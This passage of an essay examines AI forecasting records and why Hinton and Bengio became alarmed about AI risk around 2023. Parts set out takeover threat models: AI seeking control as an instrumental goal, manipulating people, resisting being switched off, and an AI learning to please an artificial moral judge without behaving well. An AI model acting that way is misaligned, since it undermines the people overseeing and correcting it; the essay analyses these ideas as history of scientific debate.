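The MATH result was a real surprise, although the exact size of the miss depends on Google having published Minerva on the day of the deadline. A day earlier the published record was still 6.9%, and the forecast of 12.7% would have looked too optimistic. Another reason to discount the miss is that Hypermind's website limited how uncertain a forecaster could claim to be. But Steinhardt had also paid Samotsvety, a group with a good track record, about $2,500 for a separate forecast without those limits. The group was asked about 2026, and even for that year it gave only about a one-in-four chance of a score above 50.3%.

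Steinhardt suspected that the typical AI researcher would have done even worse than the forecasters. When his group released MATH, at least one person told them it was pointless because the problems were so far beyond what AI could do. He revised his opinion of researchers a year later in *AI forecasting two years in* (2023), which looked at a separate tournament from 2022. AI experts in that tournament had predicted MATH and MMLU scores more accurately than "superforecasters", people with a strong general record of prediction. He thought one reason was effort, since the experts in the tournament had to give careful numbers, while his earlier impression of experts came from casual conversations. Hinton's date of 2070 was also a casual remark.

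Steinhardt also made his own forecasts in July 2022, about two weeks after Minerva. He gave roughly a one-in-three chance that the best MMLU score by June 2023 would be at least 86.4%, which is what GPT-4 went on to score. GPT-4's score was therefore well within what a close observer expected four months before ChatGPT came out. This is one forecaster and one test, and a person can predict a score without seeing what it implies. Still, it suggests that most of the surprising evidence was already available by the summer of 2022.

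### What researchers expected

The research group AI Impacts surveyed the field on either side of ChatGPT. For AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), it contacted about 4,271 people who had published at two leading AI conferences and received 738 responses between 12 June and 3 August. In October 2023 the group wrote to researchers from six conferences and journals and offered them $50 each. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, report 2,778 responses, or 15% of those they reached. (Bengio is among the respondents who agreed to be named, but the answers are anonymous.)

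Both surveys asked when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers", assuming that science continues without major disruption. This is a demanding definition of human-level AI because it includes physical work. Other questions were about the probability that AI causes "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", or that it does so because people cannot control it.

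| | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Year with a 10% chance of human-level AI | 2029 | 2027 |
| Year with a 50% chance of human-level AI | 2060 | 2047 |
| Extinction or disempowerment by AI, median | 5% | 5% |
| The same, mean | 15.7% | 16.2% |
| Extinction or disempowerment from loss of control, median | 10% | 10% |
| The same, mean | 20.5% | 19.4% |

(AI Impacts first published the 2022 date as 2059 and later corrected it. The dates come from averaging everyone's probabilities, so they are not quite the answer of a median researcher.)

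Question wording doesn't explain the 13-year shift. The researchers gave much earlier dates when asked for the year by which they saw an even chance than when asked for the chance by a given year. In 2023 the two wordings produced 17 and 34 years, but even 34 is shorter than the 37 years from both wordings combined in 2022. It is more puzzling that expected dates for 32 specific tasks, such as folding laundry, moved by only one year on average. The researchers seem to have changed their general impression of AI more than their view of any particular skill.

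The 2047 date also had a precedent in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016), which reported a median between 2040 and 2050 from Bostrom's earlier poll.

The extinction questions set no deadline, so they mostly measure whether people think advanced AI would be dangerous whenever it arrives. Respondents changed their views on when it would arrive but not on whether it could be controlled, which still implies more danger in the near term. A straight line between the two dates from the 2022 survey puts the chance of human-level AI by 2047 at about 33%, compared with 50% in the 2023 survey. If such AI has a 5% chance of causing catastrophe once it exists, the risk from AI arriving by 2047 rises from about 1.7% to 2.5%. That increase justifies somewhat more concern, but hardly a complete change of mind.

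People tend to answer such questions with round numbers, so a median can hide small changes, but the means barely moved either. If new language models were strong evidence that people would fail to control AI, one would expect the answers of 2,778 researchers who could all have seen them to show some sign of it. Someone who became more pessimistic about control in 2023 therefore probably relied on an argument that most of the field had not considered or did not accept.

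Many AI researchers had also taken the danger seriously before ChatGPT, so Hinton and Bengio were joining a common concern, though few people of their standing had voiced it. Researchers' median estimate of the chance of an "extremely bad" long-run outcome was 5% in both 2016 and 2022. The share who wanted society to prioritize AI safety research more rose from 49% to 69% between those years, and was 70% in 2023.

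More recent forecasts are not directly comparable. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey from April and May 2026 that asked when AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. This milestone is easier than AI Impacts' because it excludes physical work, but it also requires that the AI be on sale and that a majority of the panel agree that it qualifies. The median expert gave an 80% chance of this happening before 2100 and, if it does, expected it in 2050. The superforecasters' median was 2047. Allowing for the 20% chance that it does not happen this century, the experts' answers imply a 50% chance by around 2057.

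Experts who had seen the AI of 2026 oddly gave later dates for an apparently easier milestone than researchers did in 2023. The different panels and definitions may explain this, but the 2026 experts also underestimated short-term progress. Their median prediction was that, by the end of 2026, AI would be able to complete software tasks that take a skilled person 3.4 hours, with an 80% success rate. An Anthropic model reached 3.1 hours before the survey closed. According to *A visualization of changing AGI timelines 2023-2026* (2026), individual forecasters mostly moved their dates earlier in 2023 and 2024, later in 2025 and earlier again in 2026.

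### Why the warnings came only in 2023

When Hinton spoke to CBS on 1 March 2023, the scaling laws were three years old, GPT-3 was nearly three, PaLM was eleven months old and Minerva was eight months old. If these results were grounds for alarm, most of those grounds had existed for some time.

Hinton and Bengio were not unusually slow to react. AI Impacts ran its 2022 survey of researchers after the scaling laws, GPT-3 and PaLM, and partly after Minerva, yet the forecast date for human-level AI was only one year earlier than in 2016. Over the next fourteen months, it moved 13 years earlier. The one-year change may understate how much the earlier results mattered, because forecasts had moved later in between. In 2019, Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues resurveyed researchers who had answered in 2016 and found that their date had slipped from 2062 to 2076 (*Forecasting AI Progress*, 2022). But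 they worded the question differently, and on the most direct comparison, between the AI Impacts surveys, the field reacted far more to the year of ChatGPT and GPT-4 than to the previous six years.

The dates suggest that GPT-4 was not decisive for Hinton, who gave CBS his new estimate two weeks before OpenAI released it. He could have encountered it earlier through Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which had been running a version since February, but there is no sign that this changed his mind. The dates fit Bengio better, because he signed the pause letter fifteen days after the release, but he said his views began to change in the months after ChatGPT came out. GPT-4's scores were also roughly what the existing trend implied, as Steinhardt's forecast and OpenAI's own predictions of its loss show.

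Low attention explains more. Hinton discussed GPT-3 in 2020, but he could have known about it without following its successors' scores or considering what they implied about AI timelines. Even people who were paid to follow those scores missed a lot. In the first round of the 2022 tournament, superforecasters were 95% sure that the best MATH score in 2024 would be below 55%, at about the time Minerva reached 50%. Hinton, whose main interest was the brain, could easily have missed as much.

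Trying a system for oneself could also have made a difference, partly because a conversation is more vivid than a table of scores. It can also be better evidence. A company may publish only its best examples, and a model may have seen a test's questions during training, but neither is a concern when a person types in a problem they have just made up. An hour with ChatGPT was therefore real evidence for someone who distrusted the benchmarks, though it should have added little for someone who already accepted them. Researchers had also been able to use OpenAI's earlier models before ChatGPT existed.

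The most likely explanation for the lag is therefore that ChatGPT led people to take in evidence that had been accumulating since 2020. If so, they were still learning from evidence, but late. Absorbing three years of results in a few months can make progress seem more sudden than it was, which may partly explain the acceleration that Bengio described in April 2023.

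## The reasons Hinton gave in 2023

Hinton explained his change of mind most fully on 3 May 2023, two days after announcing that he was leaving Google. He was speaking to EmTech Digital, an MIT Technology Review conference, and Coconote's *Hinton's Insights on AI's Future* has a transcript. He said that over the previous few months he had completely given up his old view that the brain was better than computer models. He now thought that the models learned differently from the brain, and probably better.

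### Copies that learn together

A digital computer follows its instructions exactly, so engineers can run many copies of one network on separate machines and be sure that they all behave alike. Hinton's example was 10,000 copies, each looking at different data. Each copy works out how its weights (the strengths of its connections) should change to deal better with what it has just seen. The copies send one another these proposed changes, and every copy applies the average. If n copies start with the same weights w and propose the changes d₁ to dₙ, each of them ends up with

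w + (d₁ + d₂ + … + dₙ) / n

The copies are then identical again, and each has learned from data that only the others saw. They can repeat the process with new data.

Brains cannot do this because they are analog, meaning they use continuously varying signals in cells that all behave a little differently. In December 2022 Hinton told Radical Ventures, an investment firm, that a weight's meaning depends on where the connection leads and how those particular cells respond. People therefore cannot share their weights and have to teach one another through language, as he had said in 2018. At EmTech, Hinton called teaching quantum mechanics this way "a long painful process".

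He asked the audience to compare a doctor who has seen a thousand patients with one who has seen 100 million. If a disease affects one person in 100,000, the first doctor has probably never seen a case, while the second has seen about a thousand and may have noticed what they have in common.

The difference in speed looks enormous. Speech carries about 39 bits a second, a rate that linguists have found to be similar across languages. A network with a trillion weights, each stored as a 16-bit number, contains 1.6 × 10¹³ bits. Conveying them by speech would take about 13,000 years, but a link that carries 400 gigabits a second could transmit them in 40 seconds. According to CEOInterviews, a website that collects quotations, Hinton gave a lower figure on a later podcast, saying that copies of a network with a trillion connections exchange about a trillion bits. Conveying that many bits by speech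 would still take about 800 years.

But transmitting weights doesn't necessarily transmit knowledge. An untrained network's random weights take just as long to transmit as trained ones, although they contain no knowledge. A proposed change to the weights also can't carry more information than the data behind it. Suppose one copy reads a 500-word page, which takes up about 24,000 bits as ordinary text, and then proposes a trillion small changes. The other copies could have worked out the same changes by reading the page, so sending them the page would have given them the same information in far fewer bits. Receiving the changes saves them from having to do the learning themselves.

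This is still a large gain. If 10,000 copies each learn for a day and pool the results, each can benefit from up to 10,000 days of study, or 27 years. In practice the gain is smaller, because copies that read similar text produce similar changes. Also, in 2023 copies pooled what they learned only while a company was training a model. The copies of ChatGPT that talked to the public had fixed weights and learned nothing lasting from their conversations. Hinton told The Spectator that when one agent learns something "all the others know it instantly", but this was true only during training.

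### A trillion connections against 100 trillion

Hinton's other reason was that language models fit more knowledge into fewer connections than people do. At EmTech he said that they had about a trillion connections, compared with 100 trillion in a person, and that they "probably know a thousand times as much". If both figures are right, a model stores 100,000 times as much per connection as a person. He repeated the comparison on the television programme 60 Minutes in October (Fortune, 2023). He suspected that the cause was backpropagation, which he thought might be a much better way of learning than the brain's.

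He explained backpropagation to the EmTech audience by asking them to imagine a network that decides whether a photograph contains a bird. A colour photograph 100 pixels wide and 100 high is 30,000 numbers, because each pixel has a separate brightness for red, green and blue. Some units in the first layer might respond to edges, where bright pixels meet dark ones. Units in the next layer might respond to two edges that meet at a sharp angle, which could be a beak, or to a ring of edges, which could be an eye. A unit above those might respond to a beak and an eye in the right positions.

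Nobody could set all these connections by hand, so the computer adjusts them using backpropagation. The connections start with random weights, and the network might give any picture a 0.5 probability of being a bird. If the picture does show a bird, the computer takes the difference between 0.5 and the right answer, 1, and works backwards through the layers, calculating whether a little more or less activity in each unit would have improved the answer. It then adjusts the connections into that unit accordingly. After one step the network's output might be 0.501, and after a great many pictures the network has edge, beak and eye detectors that nobody designed.

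The method is efficient because a single backward pass gives the right adjustment for every connection. Changing one connection at a time to see whether the answer improved would take a trillion trials to adjust a trillion connections once. Hinton doubted that the brain could do anything similar. He told Radical Ventures that a brain would have to keep interrupting the flow of sights and sounds to send information backwards. Backpropagation also needs an exact record of how every unit responded, which digital hardware can provide by using a lot of energy.

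The comparison with the brain's 100 trillion connections is hard to interpret because many of them have nothing to do with general knowledge. Hinton said a year later, in Digital Watch's *Keynote interview with Geoffrey Hinton (remote) and Nicholas Thompson (in-person)* (2024), that the brain was designed mainly for vision and motor control, and GPT-4 never had to learn to walk. The thousandfold figure is also a guess, since nobody can measure how much a person knows.

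### How much a child hears

Language models need far more text than people do. A child who hears 20,000 words a day hears about 73 million in ten years. Google trained PaLM on 780 billion tokens, which is roughly 8,000 times as many words. By this measure, the brain is a much better learner.

Both comparisons can be right, because brains and language models face opposite problems. By the age of 75 a person has lived for about 2.4 billion seconds, so their brain has around 40,000 connections for each second of experience. With so many connections and so little experience, evolution should have favoured brains that learn a lot from each event. PaLM had 540 billion connections, or one for every 1.5 tokens of text, so its training had to store a lot of information in relatively few connections. Backpropagation is evidently very good at this, but that doesn't show it is the better way to learn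 overall.

Hinton replied to this in MIT Technology Review that spring. He argued that an adult who picks up a new task quickly has a lifetime of learning behind them, so the fair comparison is with a model that has already been trained. Such a model can also learn a new task from a few examples, and he thought the human advantage then disappears. GPT-3 had shown this ability in 2020, when Hinton still thought people were better at it. His reply works well for adults learning new tasks, but it doesn't address the learning that came before. A child becomes fluent from a tiny fraction of the text used to train a model. Evolution may have given the child a head start, and sight and touch must help, but neither counts in favour of backpropagation.

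The models' need for so much text affects the danger only if companies run out of data. When an EmTech audience member asked about this, Hinton called it "a ray of hope" that models might have used up all human knowledge. He thought the hope was faint, because images and especially video hold so much more. Hinton's two arguments are also stronger together, because weight sharing makes the need for data easier to meet. A machine can divide among 10,000 copies more data than one learner could ever get through.

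### Autocomplete and understanding

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who has criticised neural networks for decades, doubts that the models know much. He argues that they reproduce the statistical patterns of text without forming a reliable picture of the world, and that this is why they invent facts and make mistakes on slightly unusual versions of familiar problems. If he is right, much of what GPT-4 stores is not knowledge in the sense Hinton's comparison requires.

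Hinton answered this kind of criticism in an interview for Rothman's (2023) New Yorker profile, *Why the Godfather of A.I. Fears What He's Built*. He said people call language models "glorified autocomplete" without thinking through what a really good autocomplete would need. To predict the next word really well, "you have to understand what's being said". For example, it is hard to predict the total on a restaurant bill without adding up the lines above it.

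This argument is convincing about perfect prediction, but GPT-4 did not predict perfectly, and a model can predict well using shortcuts. In *I disagree with Geoff Hinton regarding “glorified autocomplete”* (2023), a statistician takes a middle position. He says that he sometimes does autocomplete thinking himself, and that it is real thinking but shallow, closer to matching patterns than to logic. If so, a chatbot could think and still be far from reasoning as people do.

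Only tests on new problems can settle how much a particular model relies on shortcuts. Hinton described one at EmTech, in which he told GPT-4 that some rooms in his house were white, some blue and some yellow, that yellow paint fades to white within a year, and that he wanted every room white in two years' time. GPT-4 advised him to paint the blue rooms yellow. Most people would have bought white paint, but the advice works, and giving it requires some grasp of what fading means and how long it takes. This was a single puzzle, and Hinton chose which one to tell, but he put GPT-4's reasoning at an IQ of only 80 or 90 and said that people were still better.

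He expected that to change, by analogy with the chess program AlphaZero, which suggests plausible moves, evaluates positions, and calculates ahead by playing out possible continuations. Without calculating ahead, it would still play quite well, by something like intuition. Hinton thought that chatbots were at that stage and that "internal reasoning" would come. As he predicted, from 2024 AI companies released models that reason at length before they answer.

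Marcus's criticism is mostly about timing. If language models lacked something essential in 2023, human-level AI was further off than Hinton thought. But engineers could still copy whatever digital network eventually reached that level, and the copies could share weights.

### Why a better learner would be dangerous

Learning quickly doesn't make a machine hostile, so Hinton also had to explain why AI might seek control. He said at EmTech that people have built-in goals, such as eating and avoiding pain, because they evolved, and that AI has none. But he worried that someone would give AI systems the ability to set their own subgoals, because this makes them more useful. A system with that ability would soon find that having more control helps with almost any other goal, which makes control what researchers call an instrumental goal. Hinton's example for The Spectator was a baby in a highchair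 who keeps dropping a spoon so that his mother will pick it up.

Hinton thought that a much more intelligent system would not need robots to get its way, because it could talk people into acting for it. It would have read "everything Machiavelli ever wrote". He compared people to a two-year-old who is offered peas or cauliflower and does not realise that he could refuse both.

Almost none of this part of the case relies on the AI of 2023. Bostrom had set out the argument about instrumental goals in *Superintelligence* nine years earlier, and Hinton repeated to The Spectator an observation he had made in 2015, about babies controlling their mothers. His one recent observation was that programmers had begun to build versions of ChatGPT that give tasks to ChatGPT, which he thought came close to setting subgoals. His main new reason for alarm was therefore that machines would be more intelligent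 than people, and sooner than he had expected, rather than a change in his view of what goals they would have.

### Old premises and new observations

| Part of Hinton's case | When it was available to him |
|---|---|
| People cannot copy knowledge from brain to brain | He said so in 2018 |
| Digital copies can pool what they learn | Engineers had done this for years |
| Control is useful for almost any goal | In print by 2014 |
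| Networks can hold more general knowledge than any person | Increasingly clear from 2020 |
| Networks can explain jokes | April 2022, with PaLM |
| Analog learning methods do not scale as well as backpropagation | His own research, up to early 2023 |
| GPT-4 can solve a puzzle he made up | March 2023 or later |

Even the method behind the chatbots was partly Hinton's own work. He told the EmTech audience that in the 1980s he and his colleagues had demonstrated backpropagation on a tiny language model, which learned from 112 examples to predict the next symbol in a string. The journalist Robert Wright interviewed him in 1983, when Hinton was cheerfully advocating an unpopular idea. Wright (2026) argues that the power of today's models was already implicit in that idea, but only vaguely, and that neither Hinton nor anyone else grasped this until much later.

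Of the new observations, Hinton most often mentioned that language models could explain jokes. He told The Spectator that PaLM's ability to do so "shocked" him and led him to conclude that this might be a much better form of intelligence. On the later podcast he said that explaining jokes "had always been a criterion for me" of real understanding, as quoted in CEOInterviews' *Geoffrey Hinton on AI understanding*. He may well have thought so privately, but the tests he proposed to interviewers in 2014 and 2018 were telling the story of a video and holding a two-hour conversation.

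He also asked ChatGPT to explain a joke of his own. Fox News had asked him for an interview, and he had thought of replying, "Fox News is an oxy moron." Rothman reports that ChatGPT explained the joke as meaning that Fox News was fake news. It added that the channel was addictive, like the drug OxyContin, only after Hinton pointed out the space before "moron". Hinton was astonished. ChatGPT could hardly have memorised the joke, because he had just made it up.

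The jokes cannot have been enough to change Hinton's mind, because he knew about them for months without sounding any alarm. The New York Times report *‘The godfather of AI’ leaves Google and warns of danger ahead* (Metz, 2023) dates his change of view to 2022, when Google and OpenAI built systems with much more data. Yet Hinton still sounded relaxed in *How Neural Networks Revolutionized AI*, a radio interview broadcast on 13 January 2023 in the On the Media episode *It’s a Machine’s World*. He said that ChatGPT's abilities were "not significantly different" from those of earlier systems. He explained weight sharing with the same example of 10,000 copies that he would use in May, and agreed that it was as if computers were telepathic. The presenter, Brooke Gladstone, asked which uses of AI concerned him, and he named autonomous weapons. When she asked about the singularity, the idea that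 AI might transform what it means to be human, he said that people and AI would quite likely reach "some kind of symbiosis".

By mid-January, Hinton had seen PaLM and ChatGPT and could explain weight sharing to a radio audience, but he had not said publicly that any of this was a threat. His work on analog computers is the best candidate explanation for why he later did. In December 2022 he was promoting what he called mortal computers, cheap analog machines that would run a large network on a few watts. Each machine would learn to use the quirks of its own circuits, so nobody could copy its knowledge to another machine, and that knowledge would be lost when the hardware failed. He imagined a toaster with the abilities of GPT-3. He had also invented a learning method for such machines, called Forward-Forward, which replaces backpropagation with two forward passes through the network, one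 on real data and one on made-up data.

Hinton knew that each of these machines would have to learn everything for itself. Training a billion of them would be "like having a billion toddlers", he told Radical Ventures. In December 2022 he presented this as an acceptable drawback in exchange for low power. In 2024 he told Nicholas Thompson that he had become scared while trying to get language models to run on 30 watts instead of megawatts. During that work, at the beginning of 2023, he "finally realized" that digital computation had something the brain could never have. He had known since at least December that digital networks could be copied and analog ones could not. At first he treated this as an inconvenience of analog machines, but within a few months he saw it as the reason digital ones would surpass them.

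His recollection fits both the dates and the way he set out his argument in lectures. *Geoff Hinton Public Lecture* (2023), from CSER, a centre for research on existential risk in Cambridge, summarises a talk he gave there on 25 May. The summary begins by contrasting digital computers with low-power analog ones. Hinton drew the same contrast in the abstract of another talk, *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?*, and wrote that backpropagation "scales much better than any procedure yet found for analog hardware".

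That last point is new evidence of a sort, since Hinton had spent years looking for such a procedure, but it is evidence about what researchers have managed to invent. Evolution had hundreds of millions of years to produce a good learning procedure for brains, and nobody knows what that procedure is. The failure of a few people to match backpropagation on analog hardware is therefore only a weak reason to think that the brain's procedure is worse.

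### What he remembered expecting

In 2023, Hinton gave two versions of how far away he had previously thought advanced AI was. He told CBS 20 to 50 years, and he told The New York Times "30 to 50 years or even longer away," a remark quoted in Popular Science's *‘Godfather of AI’ quits Google to talk openly about the dangers*.

CBS had asked Hinton about general-purpose AI, while he was talking to the Times about machines that are smarter than people, which is a higher standard and should take longer to reach. The account he gave the Times also fits his earlier statements slightly better, since "or even longer" allows for the 55 years he had implied in 2015 and the far end of his 2018 range. So although that account makes his change of mind look bigger, he probably wasn't exaggerating.

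His forecast moved about as far under either account. He told CBS that his new forecast was 20 years or less, so the earliest date in his old forecast became the latest in his new one. By the figures he gave the Times, his old range began ten years after the new one ended.

### From March to May

Hinton sounded far more alarmed in May than he had on CBS in March, when he said only that it was "not inconceivable" that AI would wipe out humanity. At the start of May he told The Spectator that there was "a significant chance" of it and that "we may be history". He told MIT Technology Review that he had "suddenly switched" his views on whether AI would become more intelligent than people, as Fortune (2023) reported. He also told CNN that he wanted to "blow the whistle", according to Smithsonian magazine.

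His view of the timing did not change much in those two months. He told CBS 20 years or less and would not rule out five, and he told The Spectator "maybe twenty years, maybe five years". His estimate of the danger may not have changed much either. In March he joked that the chance of extinction was somewhere between nothing and 100%. When The Spectator pressed him for a number, he said that someone with two alternatives and very little understanding of what is going on should say 50%, which he called a "very sloppy" version of an idea of Pascal's. Both times he was saying that he did not know. In June, in the University of Toronto's *The Godfather in Conversation*, he still said that "nobody really knows what's going to happen".

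The kind of danger Hinton talked about did change. On CBS, when the interviewer asked whether a system much smarter than people could be dangerous, he said he shared the concern "a bit" and then turned to political systems and Vladimir Putin. At EmTech, he said he was alarmed about AI taking control and would leave others to discuss its effects on jobs. When the moderator asked whether people would be safe if nobody had bad intentions, Hinton said he didn't know, though they would be safer.

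Part of the explanation is that Hinton was now free to speak. He told The Spectator that anyone who works for an organisation censors themselves to some extent, and that he no longer wanted to. Metz reports that Hinton did not want to criticise Google or other companies in public until he had resigned. While at Google, Hinton had said gloomy things about AI, including in 2015 that governments would use it to terrorise people, but that remark blamed governments. Saying that the technology itself might take over would have criticised what his employer was building.

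His later account supports this. He told Thompson in 2024 that he became "acutely aware" of the existential threat at the beginning of 2023, and that around March he began talking to other people who feared it, such as Roger Grosse, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto. They encouraged him to go public, and he then decided to leave Google. If he remembers the order correctly, he was already worried when he played down the threat to CBS on 1 March. Nothing he said in public at the time confirms this. But soon afterwards, in May 2023, he told the EmTech audience much the same story, about a professor he thought highly of who had urged him to speak out because people were "blind to this danger" and would listen to him.

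His fond remarks about AI in the meantime are weak evidence of what he thought about its risks. Newser, citing Gizmodo, notes that he was calling AI "humanity's butterfly" only a few months before he left Google. He was still comparing a language model to a butterfly when he talked to Rothman that autumn, after six months of public warnings.

Most of the change in Hinton's beliefs, at least about timing, had therefore probably happened by 1 March. He either was still developing his fear that AI itself would take control then or preferred not to discuss it. GPT-4 came out two weeks later and impressed him, but in the same weeks he was talking to worried colleagues and deciding to resign. Either could have made him sound more alarmed, even without a new model.

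## Bengio before and after ChatGPT

Bengio had heard the case for fearing AI takeover long before ChatGPT. One of his students worried about takeover, he heard it discussed at a conference, and he read a book about it before the book was published.

### Possible, but not soon

In January 2015, journalists were asking AI researchers about Elon Musk's remark that AI was potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons. Popular Science's *Bill Gates Fears A.I., But A.I. Researchers Know Better* (2015) describes Bengio as talking about the present "without slamming the door on the future unknown". He was blunter a year later, when Knight asked him in *Will Machines Eliminate Us?* (2016) whether AI might start improving itself and become hard to control. Bengio answered that this was "not how AI is built these days", since networks learned very slowly, from millions of examples, and only in specialised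 ways. He said he used to think the field should be called "artificial stupidity". He agreed that people ought to discuss the long-term consequences of AI, but he was more worried about lost jobs and about misuse, such as military uses and manipulative advertising.

He also told Knight that a machine would count as understanding language if it could answer any question about a paragraph as reasonably as a human would. "We are still far from that," he said. ChatGPT could usually do this less than seven years later, so Bengio was surprised by an ability he had already described.

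Bengio's attitude to AI risk was already softening. In *Yoshua Bengio on AI progress, hype and risks*, a LessWrong discussion of the Knight interview, a doctoral student from his lab wrote that they had talked several times and that Bengio "has moved on this issue". The student was apparently David Krueger, who answered a follow-up question six years later. Bengio remembers Krueger influencing him less than the comment suggests. In Obsolete's *Yoshua Bengio on Why AI Labs are “Playing Dice with Humanity’s Future”*, an interview from autumn 2023, he said that Krueger had been very concerned about the subject but that he "didn't really pay too much attention" himself.

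Bengio paid more attention to AI safety in January 2017, at the Future of Life Institute's conference on beneficial AI. In *Yoshua Bengio Interview* (Conn, 2017), he agreed that he had not thought about it as much before and said that the discussions "left a strong impression on me". He found the proposals of Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, "pretty inspiring". The conference produced a list of principles, one of which called for highly autonomous AI whose goals "can be assured" to match human values. Bengio signed the list but thought "assured" was too strong. He said that many human values are innate and might be hard to get into a machine through either learning or philosophy, so complete alignment might not be possible.

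That was a mild belief about control, almost six years before ChatGPT, but he acted on it. In July, Open Philanthropy (2017), a funder concerned with global catastrophes, announced $1.6 million over four years for Bengio and his co-investigators to study AI safety. It reported "significant overlap" between his perspective on the subject and its own, although some of its advisers had reservations about his research plan. Bengio had said that $400,000 a year was all he could use productively. In *MILA gets a grant for AI safety research*, another online discussion, a commenter who had met him three years earlier remembered him as "pretty dismissive of the whole issue" and called this a large change of mind.

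That October, the host of the podcast Voices in AI (2017) asked Bengio whether people would ever build an AI as versatile as a human. "Certainly," he said. When asked for a date, he compared researchers to climbers whose mountain hides higher ones behind it. If existing concepts were enough, with some incremental work and more computing power, human-level AI might arrive in "maybe ten years". If researchers met an unforeseen obstacle, they could be stuck for a hundred years.

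Bengio sounded much more dismissive in 2018. In the interview that Packt Publishing printed, Martin Ford asked him about the warnings from Musk and the physicist Stephen Hawking that a superintelligent AI might improve itself in a loop and threaten humanity's existence. "I'm not concerned about these things," Bengio replied, though he thought it fine that some people studied them. He said such scenarios were not compatible with how researchers built AI at the time. Things might be different in a few decades, but for now he considered this "science fiction". He also thought these fears might be distracting people from killer robots and biased data.

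His reason for this apparent retreat from what he had said in 2017 was the state of the technology. He told Ford that takeover was far off and did not deserve much attention, but he did not say that people would be able to control a machine more intelligent than themselves. His dismissal was still strongly worded for someone whose group had received a safety grant the year before, and he had the chance to revise it. He evidently regarded AI safety as a worthwhile research problem rather than a danger.

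### What Russell's argument had changed by 2019

Russell's book *Human Compatible* (2019) argues that engineers usually build AI to pursue a fixed objective, but nobody can write down everything people care about. A powerful enough machine may therefore do great harm in achieving its objective. Russell proposes making the machine uncertain about what people want, so that it avoids actions that might hurt them. None of this depends on a new result about what AI can do, so if the book changed Bengio's mind, it did so through argument rather than new evidence.

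Bengio read Russell's *Human Compatible* before publication. *Thoughts on "Human-Compatible"*, a review, quotes his endorsement, "Essential reading if you care about our future." Endorsements are usually generous, so this is weak evidence of his views. Judea Pearl, another Turing Award winner, went further and wrote that the book had made him "a convert to Russell's concerns".

Better evidence comes from a Facebook argument between LeCun and Russell in the same year, preserved in *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*. LeCun held that intelligence brings no drive to dominate, while Russell held that almost any goal gives a machine a reason not to be switched off. Bengio asked LeCun to answer Russell's point and then summarised both sides. He thought the question depended on whether people could make a machine's values match their own. He wrote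 that it was "not clear we can for sure", though it seemed reasonable to expect that they could in the future. He thought AI might one day surpass people in ways that defeated their attempts to give it harmless objectives, although probably not soon. He found it hard "to completely deny that possibility" and wanted more research on it.

Bengio also raised his own technical objection to LeCun's suggestion that a second, equally powerful AI could set the first one's objectives. LeCun had compared this to generative adversarial networks, in which one network makes pictures, for example, and another judges whether they look real. Bengio replied that such judges tend to be biased. If the judge never changes, the first network learns to keep producing the same kind of output, because that is what the judge rewards. An AI trained to satisfy an artificial judge of morality might similarly learn to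 please the judge without behaving well. The detail of his objection suggests that Bengio was not merely being polite to Russell.

By 2019, then, arguments had led Bengio to doubt that people could reliably control very advanced AI. He credits Russell's book. He told Obsolete that five or ten years earlier he would perhaps have said that engineers could simply design smarter machines to be obedient, and that reading Russell made him begin to see how hard this was. But five years earlier was 2018, and he had told Conn in January 2017 that complete alignment might be impossible. He was a little less complacent than he remembers. He had already encountered Russell's ideas at the conference, and the book probably strengthened a doubt he already had.

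The doubt had little effect on what Bengio chose to warn about. In early 2022, he wrote a post, *Superintelligence*, in response to a newspaper article that predicted AI could surpass the human brain by 2029. He was confident that people would be able to build AIs more intelligent than themselves, but he saw no scientific basis for putting a date on it and compared those who did to Nostradamus. He discussed the dangers of misuse, killer drones and discrimination, but not of losing control of a superintelligence, although the post was a natural place to mention it.

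### Looking for ChatGPT's failures

In his August 2023 essay on the psychology of AI researchers, Bengio wrote that his immediate reaction to ChatGPT was to look for its failures. He found unusual cases in which it contradicted itself or made no sense, which suggested to him that it was still far from System 2 abilities, meaning slow, deliberate reasoning. He had been trying to bring such reasoning into deep learning for almost a decade, beginning with the work on attention that later led to the design of large language models.

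Within a month or two, Bengio was more and more impressed. The best systems had largely mastered language and were "essentially passing the Turing test", which he called completely unexpected. ChatGPT still made things up, but in most cases it could at least produce the appearance of reasoning. When GPT-4 came out in March, he saw clear progress on System 2. He thought OpenAI had probably kept the same basic design and only used more computing power, longer training or better data, though OpenAI did not publish the details. Several researchers, including Bengio, had argued in print that System 2 would need ingredients that such models lacked.

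The order of events supports Bengio's account, because someone looking for reasons to be alarmed does not usually start by collecting ChatGPT's failures. The essay is a recollection from about eight months later, but his April 2023 statement had already mentioned an "unexpected acceleration".

Bengio's surprise at ChatGPT's command of language also fits what he had said before. In 2018 he told Ford, in the Packt Publishing interview, that it was hard for a computer to get the meaning of words just by reading "lots and lots of text". It would need to link the words to real things, perhaps through images, or by acting in a virtual world as a child acts in the real one. ChatGPT had learned mostly from text, so its fluency was evidence against a view he had published.

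Surprise alone cannot explain Bengio's alarm, because earlier progress had surprised him without making him fear a takeover. He told Ford that nobody in his field had expected the breakthroughs in speech recognition, computer vision, translation and the game of Go. In 2014 his own group's program for captioning photographs amazed him, and a year earlier he would have said it could not be done so soon.

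### Why the missing ingredient mattered

Bengio thought the earlier breakthroughs had mostly solved perception. ChatGPT and GPT-4 made progress on what he believed was still missing. A researcher who has spent years working on a missing capability can learn more from such progress than an outsider can, because he has specific expectations that it can prove wrong.

The same evidence can affect two people differently, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose Bengio had been 80% sure that deliberate reasoning needed a new design principle. Suppose he also thought that scale alone had a 20% chance of producing visible progress if he was right, and an 80% chance if he was wrong. When he saw the progress, his confidence should have fallen to 50%. An outsider who didn't know that GPT-4 probably had much the same design as its predecessors would have found its improvement about equally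 likely whether or not a new principle was needed, and would have learned almost nothing about that question.

Bengio also had some evidence that outsiders lacked, because for over two years he had been developing a new way to train large networks that might close the System 2 gap. Human-level AI was close if scale was enough, and if it wasn't, he thought he might already have part of what was missing. In the terms he had used on Voices in AI in 2017, he could no longer be as confident that a hundred-year obstacle lay behind the mountain, and the ten-year path looked more likely.

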